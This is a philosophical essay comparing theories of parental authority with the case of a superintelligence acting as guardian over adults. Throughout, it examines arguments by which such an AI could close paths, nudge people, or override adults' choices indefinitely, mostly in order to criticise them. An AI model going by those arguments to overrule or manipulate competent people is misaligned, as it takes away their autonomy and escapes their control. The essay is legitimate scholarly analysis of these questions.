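Tocqueville conceded that an elected guardian is far better than one who answers to nobody, but he thought voters leave their dependence only long enough to choose a master. He worried more about control over small decisions than over great ones, because people meet it every day and slowly lose the habit of deciding, until they can't choose their rulers sensibly either. This counts against the LessWrong plan to reserve the crucial decisions for people, since by his account they would get worse at those too. But he was forecasting something he said had no precedent. Elected governments have since taken on many of the tasks he described, and their citizens still vote them out, so the decline is evidently not automatic.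 Tocqueville himself hoped that local bodies, private associations, courts and a free press would prevent it.

His test is also looser than it sounds, because it concerns the guardian's aim. A guardian could sincerely aim at its wards' adulthood and never find them ready. (Mill later excused despotism over colonised peoples provided it aimed at their improvement.) Locke's test is stricter, since it sets a standard the ward can meet whatever the guardian intends.

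### What Filmer can still answer

Hardly anyone now believes Filmer's claim that kings inherit their power from Adam, and Locke's picture of parents is close to common sense. Filmer's criticisms of his opponents have lasted better than his own theory.

Filmer asked who had ever consented to government. He argued that people are born and die every minute, that infants can't agree to anything, and that a majority binds only those who have accepted majority rule. If parents can consent for their children, he reasoned, the children aren't born free, and if children become free at some age, their parents' consent no longer binds them after that. Locke agreed that parents' consent doesn't bind grown children and said they may choose their own country, though anyone who accepts inherited land submits to the government there. Kant didn't require actual consent and asked only whether a people could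 have agreed to a law. Anyone who wants humanity to consent to a superintelligence has the same difficulty, because the agreement would have to bind people born after it was made.

Filmer also denied that growing up ends the need for government. He thought Adam would have governed his children even if nobody had sinned, because blameless people still need someone to settle matters that could go either way. A modern example is which side of the road to drive on. Filmer's point seems right, and it means a superintelligence could claim authority over competent adults as a coordinator. Locke could reply that adults do need government, but that the same law should bind father and son.

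Filmer's hardest question was who would decide whether a ruler had kept a promise to stay within limits. When a subject complains that the king has broken the limits, either the king decides, and the limits mean little, or the people decide, and they are the real sovereign. Filmer concluded too quickly that supreme power cannot be limited. Countries with independent courts have divided power for centuries, because no one part of the state is strong enough to ignore the others. A superintelligence might be strong enough, so Filmer's question applies to any promise it made to release humanity.

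## Why adults may overrule children, and when that permission ends

Locke held that parents may give orders because their children can't yet reason. Most modern philosophers also base parental authority on something children lack, though they disagree about what it is. One bases it on something about the parents instead. The objection from permanent childhood assumes that parental authority is meant, at least partly, to make the child independent. If the authority has some other basis, a superintelligence might have authority over humans on the same basis and never have to give it up.

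Schrag observed in *The Child in the Moral Order* (1977) that even societies that dislike paternalism practise it on everyone for at least a quarter of their lives. If children are persons, this paternalism needs defending, because the same treatment of adults would count as oppression. Noggle's *Special Agents* (2002) separates a parent's duty to look after a child from the parent's authority over her. A superintelligence might likewise have a duty to look after adults without authority over them.

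Suppose ten-year-old Ines wants to walk alone over a snowy mountain pass to visit her cousins, and her father forbids it. At forty she is a competent mountaineer and plans the same crossing, alone and in winter. A superintelligence calculates that she has a one in fifty chance of dying, and it closes the path to her. It has the odds right and wishes her well. Nobody depends on her and no rescuer would have to go after her, so she risks only her own life. Nearly everyone would side with the father. Whether the superintelligence may also stop her depends on why her father was allowed to.

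### Children choose badly

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may use force on a person only to prevent harm to others, never for that person's own good. He exempted children, because someone has to protect them from their own actions.

Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism*, from the early 1970s, reconstructs the reasoning behind Mill's rule. Mill thought that forcing adults for their own good either fails or does more harm than it prevents, because ordinary adults know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does and care more about how their lives go. Neither claim holds for Ines at ten. She doesn't know what a night in the snow is like, and her father cares about her life as much as she does. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart complained that Mill credited everybody with the psychology of a middle-aged man who has settled desires and knows what he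 wants, which more or less describes Ines at forty.

Mill considered it his strongest argument that when the public interferes in private life, it probably does so wrongly and in the wrong place. He had in mind majorities that turn their distastes into law, such as the Puritans, who suppressed music, dancing and the theatre wherever they had power. This argument has little force against a superintelligence that has no distaste for mountaineering and is right about the snow. If it had known Ines since birth, it might even understand her feelings better than she does.

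An example in the last chapter of *On Liberty* gives her a better defence. A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, other people may only warn him, because nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill again made an exception for children, and for people too delirious or agitated to think. So the father may turn Ines back when she is ten. At forty she faces only a risk of harm, and a superintelligence would nearly always have time to warn her. It may know the odds better than she does, but it can't tell from them how much the crossing is worth to her.

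Dworkin found another argument in Mill, that choosing for oneself is valuable even when the choice is unwise, and that coercing a man for his own good denies that he is an independent person. Because this argument isn't about welfare, improving the guardian doesn't weaken it. But it doesn't explain why a ten-year-old isn't an independent person too.

Mill thought compulsion has to stop once people can improve through "conviction or persuasion". He applied the same test to whole societies to excuse colonial despotism, and someone could extend it to justify a superintelligence ruling all of humanity. But the test depends on what the ward can do, however clever the ruler is, and Ines can read an avalanche forecast and change her mind. Mill also distrusted rulers who describe a restriction as training. He wrote that limiting the number of beer-houses to keep workers sober treats them as children.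 He thought nobody who valued freedom would accept this unless every effort to govern the workers as free people had failed.

Other writers judge by results without adopting Mill's absolute rule. Schapiro, in *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), calls the claim that children choose badly the "proficiency argument", and finds versions of it in Samantha Brennan, Laura Purdy and much of the recent literature. If only results count, adults may overrule children for as long as this does more good than harm, with the children's frustration counted as a harm. The same calculation has to show that adults should leave one another alone, even though some of them also choose badly. With human guardians it probably does. With a superintelligence as guardian, it might instead justify overruling adults, and the path would then stay closed to Ines at forty, because her independence would count only as far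 as it made somebody's life go better.

The child liberationist Howard Cohen accepted that children choose worse than adults but denied that this permits anyone to overrule them. Adults facing a hard legal or financial decision hire an adviser, whom they are free to ignore, and Cohen thought children should have such advisers from a very young age. Few people would rely on advice alone to keep a ten-year-old safe on a mountain. For adults, though, a superintelligence makes Cohen's argument stronger. The better its advice, the better Ines will choose, and the less she would gain from being forced. Anyone who still wants to close the path has to show that she would ignore good advice often enough to justify closing it.

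### The grown child will approve

In Dworkin's own account, parents may restrict children, and often must, because children lack some of the abilities that rational decisions require, such as putting off a pleasure for long, and because some of the dangers they face can do permanent harm. But he adds the condition that the parent is making a "wager" that the child will later see the restriction as wise. He calls this later approval "future-oriented consent". Ines's father bets that at twenty she will be glad he stopped her, and he loses if she knows the mountains well by then and decides that he was merely timid.

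Dworkin was wary of extending this to adults. Idealist philosophers had argued that adults are often as ignorant and weak-willed as children, so anyone who overrules them is only doing what they would do if they were fully rational, and isn't really interfering with their freedom. Dworkin thought Isaiah Berlin had exposed the dangers of this reasoning. A superintelligence could use the same reasoning to justify overruling every adult.

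For adults, Dworkin asked which restrictions fully rational people would accept in advance as insurance against their own weaknesses. He thought they would want some protection from dangerous choices they can't reverse, from choices they make under great pressure, and from dangers they know about but don't fully appreciate. Even then, he often preferred delay to prohibition. For suicide, he imagined a waiting period and a board that would have to talk to the person but could not refuse permission.

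Ines's crossing is dangerous, and death is irreversible. But Dworkin thought people are entitled to take some very great risks, such as climbing mountains. Requiring a seat belt hardly changes driving, whereas banning climbing takes away the whole activity, which may be central to a climber's idea of who she is. He also wanted the authorities to use the least restrictive means, even at great expense. On his view, a superintelligence could perhaps make Ines carry a beacon or wait a day for better weather, but it could not close the path. Dworkin wanted narrow limits partly because of the "ignorance, ill-will and stupidity" available to lawmakers. That reason would no longer apply with a superintelligence in charge, but his point about climbing doesn't depend on who makes the laws.

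Later consent requires a ward who can judge the guardian's decision and might judge against it. This gives the ward some independence but doesn't free her from the guardian. A superintelligence could keep Ines off the pass at forty because it expects her to thank it at fifty, and then keep her from something else at fifty. If she thanked it every time, its predictions would all prove correct and it would never give up its authority. *The Duty Against Paternalism* treats consent as the only justification for intervening in anyone's life, but allows the consent to come afterwards. A machine that could predict gratitude accurately might claim broad permission to intervene under such a rule, although predicted consent is not yet consent. The thanks would also be poor evidence if the guardian had shaped the person who gave them.

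Dworkin leaned towards independence. He thought rational people would agree most readily to paternalism that protects their ability to make and carry out their own decisions, and Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, reads Dworkin's essay as concluding something close to this. This view also explains why the law refuses to let a man sell himself into slavery, a restriction Mill accepted. Dworkin thought the main reason to stop him is to preserve the choices he could make later. The same reason would count against signing away all our later choices to a superintelligence, which Kant's rule against permanent guardianship also forbids.

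### A child is not yet herself

Treating someone like a child is usually wrong unless she is one. In *What is a child?*, Schapiro (1999) says this means, roughly, treating her as if her life were not quite her own to lead, and asks what could justify it.

Schapiro doesn't think bad judgement could justify overruling children. An injured adult may refuse life-saving treatment, and a blind adult may decline a guide dog, even if that is unwise. If an adult's right to choose doesn't depend on choosing well, it is odd to make a child's right depend on it. Schapiro's answer is that a child is not yet herself, and so can't make choices that are fully her own, whether good or bad. She compares this with severe depression. A woman who normally likes her job decides during a depressive episode to resign. Her friend pretends to drive her to work but takes her to a place where she usually feels better.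 Schapiro argues that if the friend may do this, it is because the woman isn't herself, so the friend isn't really overruling her.

The idea comes from Kant. Instinct governs what animals do, but humans can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, and they need principles of their own to answer. Small children have begun to ask but have no settled principles. Schapiro compares them with people who have no government, and who need somebody to decide who owns what but have no authority that can do it. An adult has what Schapiro calls character, a basic plan of life that puts her wishes in order, according to *PLATO's What is a child*, a summary from an American organisation that promotes philosophy in schools. Children try out different selves in play until one of them holds together. Schapiro calls childhood a "predicament", because a child needs a will of her own in order to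 choose and doesn't have one yet, and adults have a duty to help her out of it. (Gheaus places this with the traditional view of children as unfinished adults.)

When Ines says at ten that she will cross the pass, she means it, but her character isn't settled yet. So when her father refuses, he isn't overriding a decision that was fully hers.

In 1999, Schapiro held that children acquire a will gradually, gaining authority over one "domain of discretion" after another. Adults should respect a child's choices in the domains she has gained, but may still decide for her in the rest. Ines might have authority over her clothes at seven, her friendships at twelve, and going into the mountains only much later.

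Schapiro had revised this view by 2003. In her later account, the fact that children's choices aren't fully their own explains only why adults as a class may decide which freedoms children get. Adults may consider competence when they make those decisions. For example, when deciding whether a teenager may drive, they ask how likely he is to crash, not whether the crash would truly be his own act.

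Schapiro's order of questions protects Ines at forty because her choices are already her own, so how well she chooses doesn't matter. Schapiro remarks that men once had the power to restrict women's rights but were never entitled to decide which rights women should have. A superintelligence could have the same power over Ines, and far better judgement than those men, and still be no more entitled to use it.

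Adults must justify their authority even over real children. If a child can't govern herself, either her instincts control her or adults do. Adults must do better than instinct would, by protecting her interests and helping her become able to govern herself. Schapiro says that kind but "infantilizing" rule falls short. Adults should also give their orders a principled form that the child could one day adopt as her own law, and Schapiro thinks only full persons, who act on principles themselves, can do this. A superintelligence that raised children to need it forever would therefore fail as a parent, even if the children were happy. By this standard, the parental superintelligence in the LessWrong post has the right aim, because it values its children's autonomy. But most adults already have the autonomy it would be helping them acquire.

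### Schroeder's objections to Schapiro

Schroeder doubts that a child's condition can explain all this. If the condition permits paternalism, it should permit it from anyone, yet strangers may not treat a child as her parents do. Schapiro can answer that the condition gives authority to adults in general, who must then divide it among themselves. Schroeder thinks this leaves out grandparents and coaches. A grandmother may offer a child a reward the parents oppose, so she can't be using authority they lent her.

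Schroeder objects to domains of discretion with an example from his own family. His children could choose their own pyjamas at two, but even when they were older they couldn't do it while jealous of the colour the other was wearing. He doubts that a child ever becomes fully autonomous across a whole domain, and concludes that what matters is whether a particular choice is the child's own. Schapiro has two replies. First, in the 2003 version, domains no longer decide which freedoms children get. Second, Schapiro aims to justify a general practice, which can be sound even when a particular use of it isn't. A student who joins a class accepts that the teacher picks the reading, even in a week when the student has a better idea. Without the domains, though, the line between child and adult is sharp again, and growing competence has to explain why adults overrule a fifteen-year-old less than a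 five-year-old.

Adults raise a harder problem because Schapiro's description of adolescents as "in search of themselves" also fits many people in their twenties and technology executives in a mid-life crisis, as Schroeder points out. Suppose Ines thought of the crossing just after a divorce, and says she needs to find out who she is. A superintelligence could then argue that her choice isn't fully her own and close the path on Schapiro's grounds. PLATO's reviewer has a similar worry, and adds that some teenagers have a more settled character than some adults. *A plea for a child-orientated ethics of childhood* (Conrad, 2025) questions the wider liberal habit of using autonomy to tell children from adults.

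Schapiro could reply that someone can have a character without being content with it. A country rewriting its constitution still has a government, and Ines still has friends, habits, regrets and some way of weighing them while she looks for a new life. This seems right about Ines, though perhaps not about every nineteen-year-old. But the depression example still leaves a gap, because it lets other people overrule an adult who isn't herself, and a superintelligence might be the only judge of when she isn't.

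### Parents help to make the person

Schroeder's own account is that paternalism means treating someone as if you were her parent, and that when it is wrong, it is wrong because you aren't. Parents have what he calls a committed, forward-looking relationship of influence with their child. They expect to affect who she becomes for many years and have committed themselves to doing so, which lets them help settle which choices turn out to be truly hers.

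When Schroeder's daughter was seven, she asked him to help her write a book. He thought it was probably a passing fancy, but he kept raising it, let her stay up late to work on it and pressed her to find the time. A couple of months later she was pressing him, and the book had become her own ambition, partly because he had pushed. Schroeder regards this kind of pushing as a bet on what kind of person the child will be, whereas Dworkin's parent bets that the child will agree with a decision. Earl Woods, who started his son Tiger on golf before the age of two, may have won his bet if Tiger now takes pride in that early work as his own. Many other golfing fathers may have lost theirs, and they may simply have overridden their children.

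On Schroeder's account, Ines's father may keep her off the pass because he is bringing her up, perhaps to love mountains and to be careful on them. But a walker with no relationship to her who met her at the snow line would surely also be right to turn her back. Mill's exception covers the walker, while Schroeder would need a separate rule for emergencies.

Schroeder insists that a parent's permission to overrule a child shrinks because the influence they can still expect to have on the child shrinks, and not the other way round. The permission does not end at a particular age, and he accepts that spouses, siblings and very close friends may sometimes be paternalistic towards each other.

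A superintelligence might fit this description uncomfortably well. It could talk to Ines every day of her life, commit to never leaving her, and affect her more than any parent could. Its influence need not fade when she is eighteen, or even forty. If authority lasts as long as influence does, a guardian can keep its authority by keeping its influence. The man on the lake could use the same argument to defend keeping his ward close for thirty years.

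Schroeder's view partly guards against this. He permits only interference that helps someone become the author of her own life, and at forty Ines already has a character, which closing the path would go against. He thinks the basic difference between children and adults is that more of a child's life lies ahead, so there is less of Ines left to shape. He also describes relationships in which each party shapes the other, and Ines might have no effect on a superintelligence.

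His remarks on the state are less helpful. He says that people can still oppose state paternalism if they are willing to argue that the state is not, or should not be, in a committed relationship of influence with each citizen. A superintelligence could easily be in such a relationship with each person. Opponents of its paternalism would then have to argue that it should not be, and his account of parents gives no reason for that.

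### Which accounts need independence

| Justification | Why her father may stop Ines at ten | When the permission ends | May a superintelligence close the path at forty? | Is independence essential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | She would choose badly | For Mill, once persuasion works; on results alone, once it does more harm than good | For Mill, no; on results alone, possibly | No, though it may be part of a good life |
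| Later consent (Dworkin) | She will probably be glad later | Once she can decide rationally, apart from limits that rational adults would accept | No, though it might impose small precautions | She must be able to judge the guardian, but need not be free of it |
| Status (Schapiro) | Her choices are not yet her own | When she has a settled will | No | Yes |
| Relationship (Schroeder) | He is helping to make her who she is | Gradually, as his influence shrinks | Probably not, but lasting influence gives it an opening | Her life must become her own, but release may never come |

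Only Schapiro fully supports the objection's first step. Dworkin and Schroeder support part of it, because each requires the ward to have a mind of her own, which she could have while still under a guardian. Consequentialists can support it only if they can show that people who run their own lives live better.

The objection could start from a weaker claim, that parents' authority rests on something children outgrow. Mill could accept this. He never made independence the purpose of a parent's authority, but Ines outgrows his exception for children when she can listen to reasons. Dworkin and Schapiro could accept it too, and Schroeder could accept it of human parents, whose influence fades. Those who look only at results could not. On their view, if a guardian can always choose better for Ines than she can, she never outgrows the father's reason for stopping her. To answer them, the objector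 has to defend her crossing itself, and explain why a woman of forty should be free to take a one in fifty chance of dying for a walk.

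## Whether age can mark the end of minority

Ines was ten when her father stopped her and forty when the superintelligence closed the path, and nearly everyone thinks the difference in age matters. The law ends minority on a particular birthday. Child liberationists object that nothing important about a person changes that day. If they are right, whatever permits adults to rule children might also permit a superintelligence to rule adults.

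### The liberationists' case

In *Free the Children; They Need Room to Grow* (1974), an article he wrote soon after his book *Escape from Childhood*, the American educator John Holt proposed offering the rights of adults to any young person, "of whatever age", who wants to use them. They could vote, work for pay, own property, direct their own education, live away from home and choose guardians other than their parents. Holt compared childhood to a walled garden that protects the small and weak. He wanted to let children who liked the garden stay, and to put a gate in the wall for those who had begun to experience it as a prison.

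Holt proposed that minority end when the ward asks for it to end, rather than at a lower fixed age. The ward on the lake could then have dismissed the man in the boat long before turning thirty. Holt distrusted people who make a life's work of helping others, because they need people who need help and tend to convince those people that they can't manage alone. Since nobody can be sure compulsory helpers will be kind or competent, he thought the only adequate protection was a right to escape them.

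A superintelligence might not need to be needed, but Holt's right to escape would still be useful because it is meant for cases where nobody can check the helper's motives. However, people who escape need somewhere to go. A teenager who leaves home can find a job, a room and other adults, but someone who renounced a superintelligence that ran the economy might find nowhere to live that it didn't manage. Holt noticed a milder version of this problem. He wrote that anyone who watches builders put up a house in a Mexican town can soon learn to help, whereas a skyscraper is a mystery even to most of the people working on it. He thought life loses meaning when most people can't understand how their needs are met.

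Richard Farson's *Birthrights* appeared in the same year. In the Youth Rights Blog (2018), an admirer writes that Farson saw the family, compulsory schooling, age limits and juvenile courts as parts of one system that kept young people "incapacitated, oppressed, and abused". Farson also thought that adults' low opinion of the young affects how young people see themselves, and even the research meant to measure their abilities. A superintelligence that assessed people raised in its care would have the same problem, because it would partly be measuring its own effect on them.

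Shulamith Firestone made a feminist argument in "Down with Childhood", a chapter of *The Dialectic of Sex* (1970), that women can't justly claim equal rights while denying them to children, and that what adults call protection is repressive control. Strinkovsky writes in *Marina Strinkovsky on Shulamith Firestone* (2014) that the book called childhood a segregationist institution.

Laura Purdy replied in *Does Women's Liberation Imply Children's Liberation?* (1988) that many children were no longer getting much protection and weren't growing up where they could learn prudence or morality. She expected equal rights for children to make this worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of her later work, adults need certain character traits to pursue their goals, and children acquire those traits only under some control and discipline, so letting them choose too early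 would spoil the adult lives in which freedom is most useful.

This is an empirical claim, and it is much more convincing about a six-year-old than about a sixteen-year-old, who may learn prudence faster by making decisions. It also does little to justify permanent guardianship, because discipline that builds character is no longer needed for that purpose once the character has formed. A superintelligence that found forty-year-olds imprudent would have to explain why more control would make them prudent when eighteen years of it had not.

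### Borrowing an adult's abilities

Howard Cohen's proposal to give children advisers, whom he called child agents, is also meant to answer the objection that children lack the abilities that rights require. In *Equal Rights for Children* (1980), he argued that children could "borrow" those abilities from their agents. In *Special Agents*, Noggle points out that such borrowing is the main purpose of fiduciary relationships. For example, a client relies on her lawyer's knowledge of the law, and nobody suggests that she should lose her right to sue because she lacks that knowledge herself.

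David Archard, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on children's rights, asks who would choose the advisers, and whether they should recommend what is best for the child or what she would choose if she were competent. He also thinks the proposal defeats itself. If the child has to follow the advice, the adviser is a guardian. If she may ignore it, she can still make all the mistakes that worried people. And if she can tell good advice from bad, she could have advised herself.

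That last step is too quick. Patients can often see that a second doctor's explanation is better than the first's, even though they couldn't have come up with either. A twelve-year-old can do this on many subjects and a three-year-old on very few, so borrowing could extend rights to a good many children but not to toddlers. Adults advised by a superintelligence could benefit in the same way, as long as they could follow its reasons. When they couldn't, they would be relying on its record, as most people do with a surgeon.

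Child agents also pose a legal difficulty. *Howard Cohen, Equal Rights for Children* (1981), a review of the book, observes that these agents would owe children active help, but that English and American law contains very few rights that oblige other people to act. The main examples are within the family, such as a child's right to support from her parents, and that right would probably weaken if she used her new rights to move out.

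### Schrag's Namuh

Schrag's *The Child in the Moral Order* opens with the Namuh, a society that a Flemish explorer supposedly discovered in the early 1700s. A class called the T's rules another called the D's, sometimes harshly. The T's say that the D's can't choose what is best for themselves, that any pain they suffer is a sign of love, and that the T's eventually free them. The explorer doubts that the D's are eventually freed. In two months he saw it happen once, to a D who looked so much like a T that the explorer took him for a freak.

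Schrag expects everyone to condemn the Namuh, and to go on condemning them even if every D is eventually freed. He then reveals that the T's are adults and the D's are children. ("Namuh" is "human" backwards, and the Namuh word for freed, "ogtel", is "let go".)

He next looks for a trait that would justify the arrangement. It would have to change fairly sharply as people grow up, affect whether they can live without a guardian, and appear near the age of majority, which he takes to be twenty-one.

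Walking and talking matter a great deal, but most children have mastered the basics by six, which is too early to mark the end of minority. Puberty comes closer to the right age and makes teenagers harder to push around, but it has no clear bearing on whether someone needs a guardian. The ability to weigh options and act on the result is obviously relevant. However, it develops so gradually that Schrag sees no more reason to draw the line near twenty-one than near eleven or thirty-one. He contrasts this with the change from night to day, which everyone can see happens in the early morning even though nobody can name the exact minute.

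The psychologist Jean Piaget described a stage of abstract reasoning that begins at about age twelve, which researchers tested with problems about pendulums. This stage doesn't reliably mark the end of minority, because many adults seem never to reach it, and some who do are very bad at acting on their conclusions. Supporting oneself isn't a reliable marker either, since a child who models may earn a living and a sick adult may not.

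Schrag concluded that no trait meets all three conditions. One could still defend ruling children by saying that people with little experience choose badly and end up less happy. This defense fits the facts and lets convention settle the exact age, but it makes adults' freedom depend on their choosing well. Schrag imagined a more complicated world in which most adults were like today's children, and farsighted people restricted their choices about diet or family planning for the same reasons adults now give for compulsory schooling. He pointed out that adults already need a doctor's permission to buy powerful drugs.

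In 1977 he had two reasons for thinking this danger small. He saw no evidence that most adults are bad judges of their own interests. He also doubted that anyone could act as their parent, because rulers without a parent's natural sympathy would almost certainly exploit them. A superintelligence of the kind Hinton hopes for would remove much of this reassurance. It would probably judge adults' interests better than they do, and it would have something that served the same purpose as a parent's sympathy.

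Schrag decided to keep a firm line between children and adults anyway, though he thought it could be as low as fourteen. He believed that how a society classifies people affects how they treat one another, and that the line is a powerful barrier to paternalism. He accepted that adults might choose badly, but thought relying on them was close to a "sure thing" compared with relying on benevolent rulers. He admitted that this resembled Plato's noble lie, except that everyone would believe it for their own good.

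Schrag's reasons for doubting a sharp difference between children and adults make it hard to keep believing in one, but his proposal doesn't depend on that belief. Courts treat an acquittal as final even though they know juries make mistakes, because letting a government keep retrying people would be worse. A society could likewise treat adults as beyond guardianship.

### Two patients with one infection

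Godwin (2020), in *Children's Capacities and Paternalism*, describes a case in which a general rule seems much harder to defend. A twelve-year-old and a forty-two-year-old arrive at a hospital with identical foot infections. Each has a 50 per cent chance of surviving on antibiotics alone and a 99 per cent chance if the doctor amputates the foot. Both understand the odds, what death is, and how normally people live with a prosthetic foot. Both would rather rely on antibiotics than lose the foot. The doctor tells both that this is a poor choice, but that only the adult's choice has to be respected.

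The doctor can't say that the adult has chosen better, because both patients have chosen the same thing. Adults may choose better about other things, but it isn't clear why that should matter to this decision.

Godwin distinguishes the ability to reach a good decision from the ability to carry it out. A man who thinks sugar has nothing to do with diabetes lacks the first, and a man who knows better but keeps buying sweets lacks the second. Someone with both abilities will change his diet unaided, so forcing him would humiliate him and achieve nothing. Adults have both abilities more often than children do, which explains why they should be left alone more often. It doesn't explain why an adult who can't stop buying sweets should be free to continue when a child with the same weakness isn't.

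Children may be bad at something that nearly every decision requires, such as thinking about the future. Godwin cites an experiment in which Atance and Meltzoff asked young children what they would need in various imagined situations, and 74 per cent of the three-year-olds and 97 per cent of the five-year-olds chose correctly. This shows only that the ability starts early, because choosing supplies for an imaginary trip is very different from deciding whether to lose a foot to save one's life. Godwin's evidence about adults is more convincing. Most people who diet to lose weight regain it, but hardly anyone thinks this gives the government the right to control what they eat.

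Godwin makes a similar objection to Schapiro's view that children's choices aren't yet their own. In a twenty-year study by Lawrence Kohlberg and colleagues, fewer than one in ten people reached the kind of moral reasoning that Kohlberg called autonomous. Schapiro could reply that a will can be settled without being philosophical, but then many twelve-year-olds may have a settled will too.

### The dilemma and a superintelligence

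Schrag and Godwin found much the same dilemma. If a lack of ability justifies ruling someone, it also justifies ruling adults who lack that ability. If it doesn't, adults lose their usual justification for ruling children.

Godwin asks whether, if ability justifies parental authority, people who are better than the average adult in some area could overrule average adults in it. The question is meant to challenge anyone who defends parental authority on this basis, but a superintelligence would make it a practical one. A defender could reply that differences in ability stop mattering once people are competent enough, though Godwin would want to know why the threshold belongs at that level. Without a threshold, the superintelligence could order the forty-two-year-old's amputation and lock the dieter's fridge. It would still have to leave alone everyone who could manage with good information,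 and it would have to count humiliation as a harm. Nearly everyone would be its ward on some particular matter, though not in general.

Now suppose that ability doesn't settle it. The superintelligence then has no right to override the adult's decision about her foot, but the doctor has no right to override the child's either. Godwin still thinks it may be right to take a gun from someone about to attempt suicide on impulse, whatever their age, because the stakes are high, the interference is small and the act probably doesn't reflect a considered judgement. This standard seems to work for Ines without mentioning her age, because she has probably given the snow very little thought at ten and has given it a great deal by forty. However, it would also let a thoughtful twelve-year-old risk death to keep a foot, which many people will find hard to accept.

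Godwin suggests that the main harm of paternalism may be the anguish and humiliation of having somebody override your will, which children feel as well. This would be a reason for a superintelligence not to interfere with adults, however badly they chose, but only if they would notice the interference. Godwin's definition of paternalism covers force and coercion but leaves out nudges. If a superintelligence arranged the patient's day so that he came to agree to the amputation, it would humiliate nobody, so anyone who objects needs a reason that doesn't depend on how he feels.

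### When an arbitrary line is justified

Archard accepts that someone a month over eighteen differs very little from someone a month under. But he replies that a four-year-old and a forty-year-old differ enormously, that the line has to be drawn somewhere, and that we have to accept hard cases near it. He would also let children acquire different rights at different ages, in a consistent order. He says it makes no sense to let a young person die in the army but not refuse medical treatment.

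This is a good defence of having an age threshold, but it doesn't show that the threshold should be eighteen. Setting a separate age for each right helps, because the range of plausible ages is then narrower. People can reasonably disagree about whether a child should be allowed to swim alone at nine or at fourteen, but thirty would clearly be too late.

The obvious alternative to using age is to test each person. Archard thinks the problems with this cannot be overcome: there are too many people to test, nobody agrees on what the test should contain, it might be biased against some groups, and the examiners might abuse it. Godwin answers that governments already examine drivers and hold hearings on whether particular adults can manage their affairs. An earlier article, *Children's Oppression, Rights and Liberation*, argues against presuming that sorting people by age is rational. Archard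 reports Godwin's argument that the state should bear the cost of testing because wrongly denying people their rights is so serious.

A superintelligence could test everybody every day, so the practical excuse for relying on age would largely disappear. But the danger of abuse would grow, because the examiner would also be the guardian. An age rule reduces that danger by leaving the guardian nothing to judge. Anyone can check a birthday, and the guardian can't postpone it by marking the ward harshly. The rule also treats people equally over a whole life, since everyone is young first.

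That reason supports a birthday as the latest date for release much better than as the earliest. Letting a capable twelve-year-old prove her competence to a court gives no guardian any new power, but letting a guardian prove that adults are incapable allows what Schrag wanted to prevent. California and Illinois had laws for emancipating minors by 1980. Under a rule that allowed only early release, the child with the infected foot could earn the right to decide, and the adult would not have to prove anything. Godwin could fairly object that this favours incapable adults over equally incapable children, but a power to turn adults back into wards is unusually dangerous. The law still needs that power for conditions such as dementia, but it requires a hearing for each person and can limit the guardianship to particular incapacities.

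Adults alive today have already passed the age of majority. A superintelligence that claimed to be their guardian would have to revoke their independence, which is a stronger step than delaying it. Humanity as a whole has no date of birth to count from, and nobody has observed other species developing under a superintelligence to learn when they were ready for independence. Any date for ending its authority over everyone would therefore be more arbitrary than eighteen, which at least reflects long experience of eighteen-year-olds. Setting a date could still be worthwhile, for the same reason that setting an age of majority is, provided that somebody could enforce it.

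## Whether a ward must be competent enough or as competent as the guardian

An age of majority is a proxy for whether the ward can manage without a guardian. But "can manage" could mean that she runs her life well enough, however much better the guardian would run it, or that she runs it nearly as well as the guardian would. Most children meet both standards at about the same time, but adults under a superintelligence might only ever meet the first.

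### Three rules

Let c stand for the ward's competence at some kind of decision, such as what to do with money, and g for the guardian's competence at the same kind of decision. Let t be a threshold, the level at which somebody decides well enough, and let d be the gap at which the guardian counts as much better than the ward. Three rules are then possible:

- Sufficient competence: the guardian has authority as long as c < t.
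- Comparative competence: the guardian has authority as long as g − c ≥ d.
- Combined: the guardian has authority as long as c < t and g − c ≥ d.

The combined rule is close to one in *Epistocratic Paternalism* (Estlund 2019), which asks whether wiser citizens should have more votes. Estlund holds that people normally have a right to make their own choices even when somebody else would choose better. His exception, the "competence gap proviso", covers people below some threshold of competence, provided that interfering would do enough to prevent serious mistakes. Despite the name, Estlund doesn't think a gap is enough, and someone who is "quite competent" probably keeps her right however competent the other person is. Using d simplifies his condition a little, since a brilliant guardian who knew nothing about the ward's life might not prevent any mistakes.

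Suppose that t is 50 and d is 20. Nobody can really measure competence this precisely, but the numbers show where the rules disagree.

| Ward and guardian | c | g | g − c | Sufficient | Comparative | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child and parent | 30 | 70 | 40 | Authority | Authority | Authority |
| Grown child and parent | 70 | 70 | 0 | None | None | None |
| Adult and cleverer neighbour | 70 | 95 | 25 | None | Authority | None |
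| Adult and superintelligence | 70 | 1,000 | 930 | None | Authority | None |

The condition g − c ≥ d is the same as c ≤ g − d, so the comparative rule also has a threshold, but it rises with the guardian's competence. For a parent at 70 it is 70 − 20 = 50, the same as the fixed threshold, which is why the rules agree about the family. For the neighbour it is 75, and for the superintelligence it is 980. An adult at 70 would have to pass 980 to be released, and that threshold would keep rising if the superintelligence kept improving.

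Under the combined rule, the effective threshold is the lower of t and g − d. A more competent guardian can therefore never raise it above t, but a less competent one can lower it. A fifteen-year-old at 45 whose mother is at 60 would already be free of her guardianship, because the gap is only 15. That looks like a fault in the rule if nobody more competent is available to look after him.

### The case for comparing

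There is a good case for giving authority to whoever is much cleverer, though it sounds like a tyrant's rule. If the point of a guardian is to prevent the harm a ward would do to herself, the gap in competence between them matters, because it largely determines how much harm the guardian can prevent. Suppose a woman with a competence score of 70 would choose a medical treatment that lets her live to 85, and a superintelligence would choose one that gives her forty more healthy years. Under the rule of sufficient competence, the superintelligence has no authority to overrule her, because she scores above 50, yet a parent may overrule a child who scores 49 to save her from a sprained wrist.

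The fixed threshold may also depend on nobody having been far above it. *Coercive paternalism and the intelligence continuum* (Cofnas, 2020) quotes the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that people are so equal in body and mind that no man can claim a benefit that others may not claim too. Hobbes admitted that some people are quicker than others but thought the difference was too small to matter, so his argument depends on the size of the gap between people. Perhaps "good enough" always meant "about as good as anybody available", in which case 70 would stop being good enough once something at 1,000 arrived. Other standards of competence do rise in this way. For example, a surgeon who operated today as the best surgeons did in 1800 would lose her licence.

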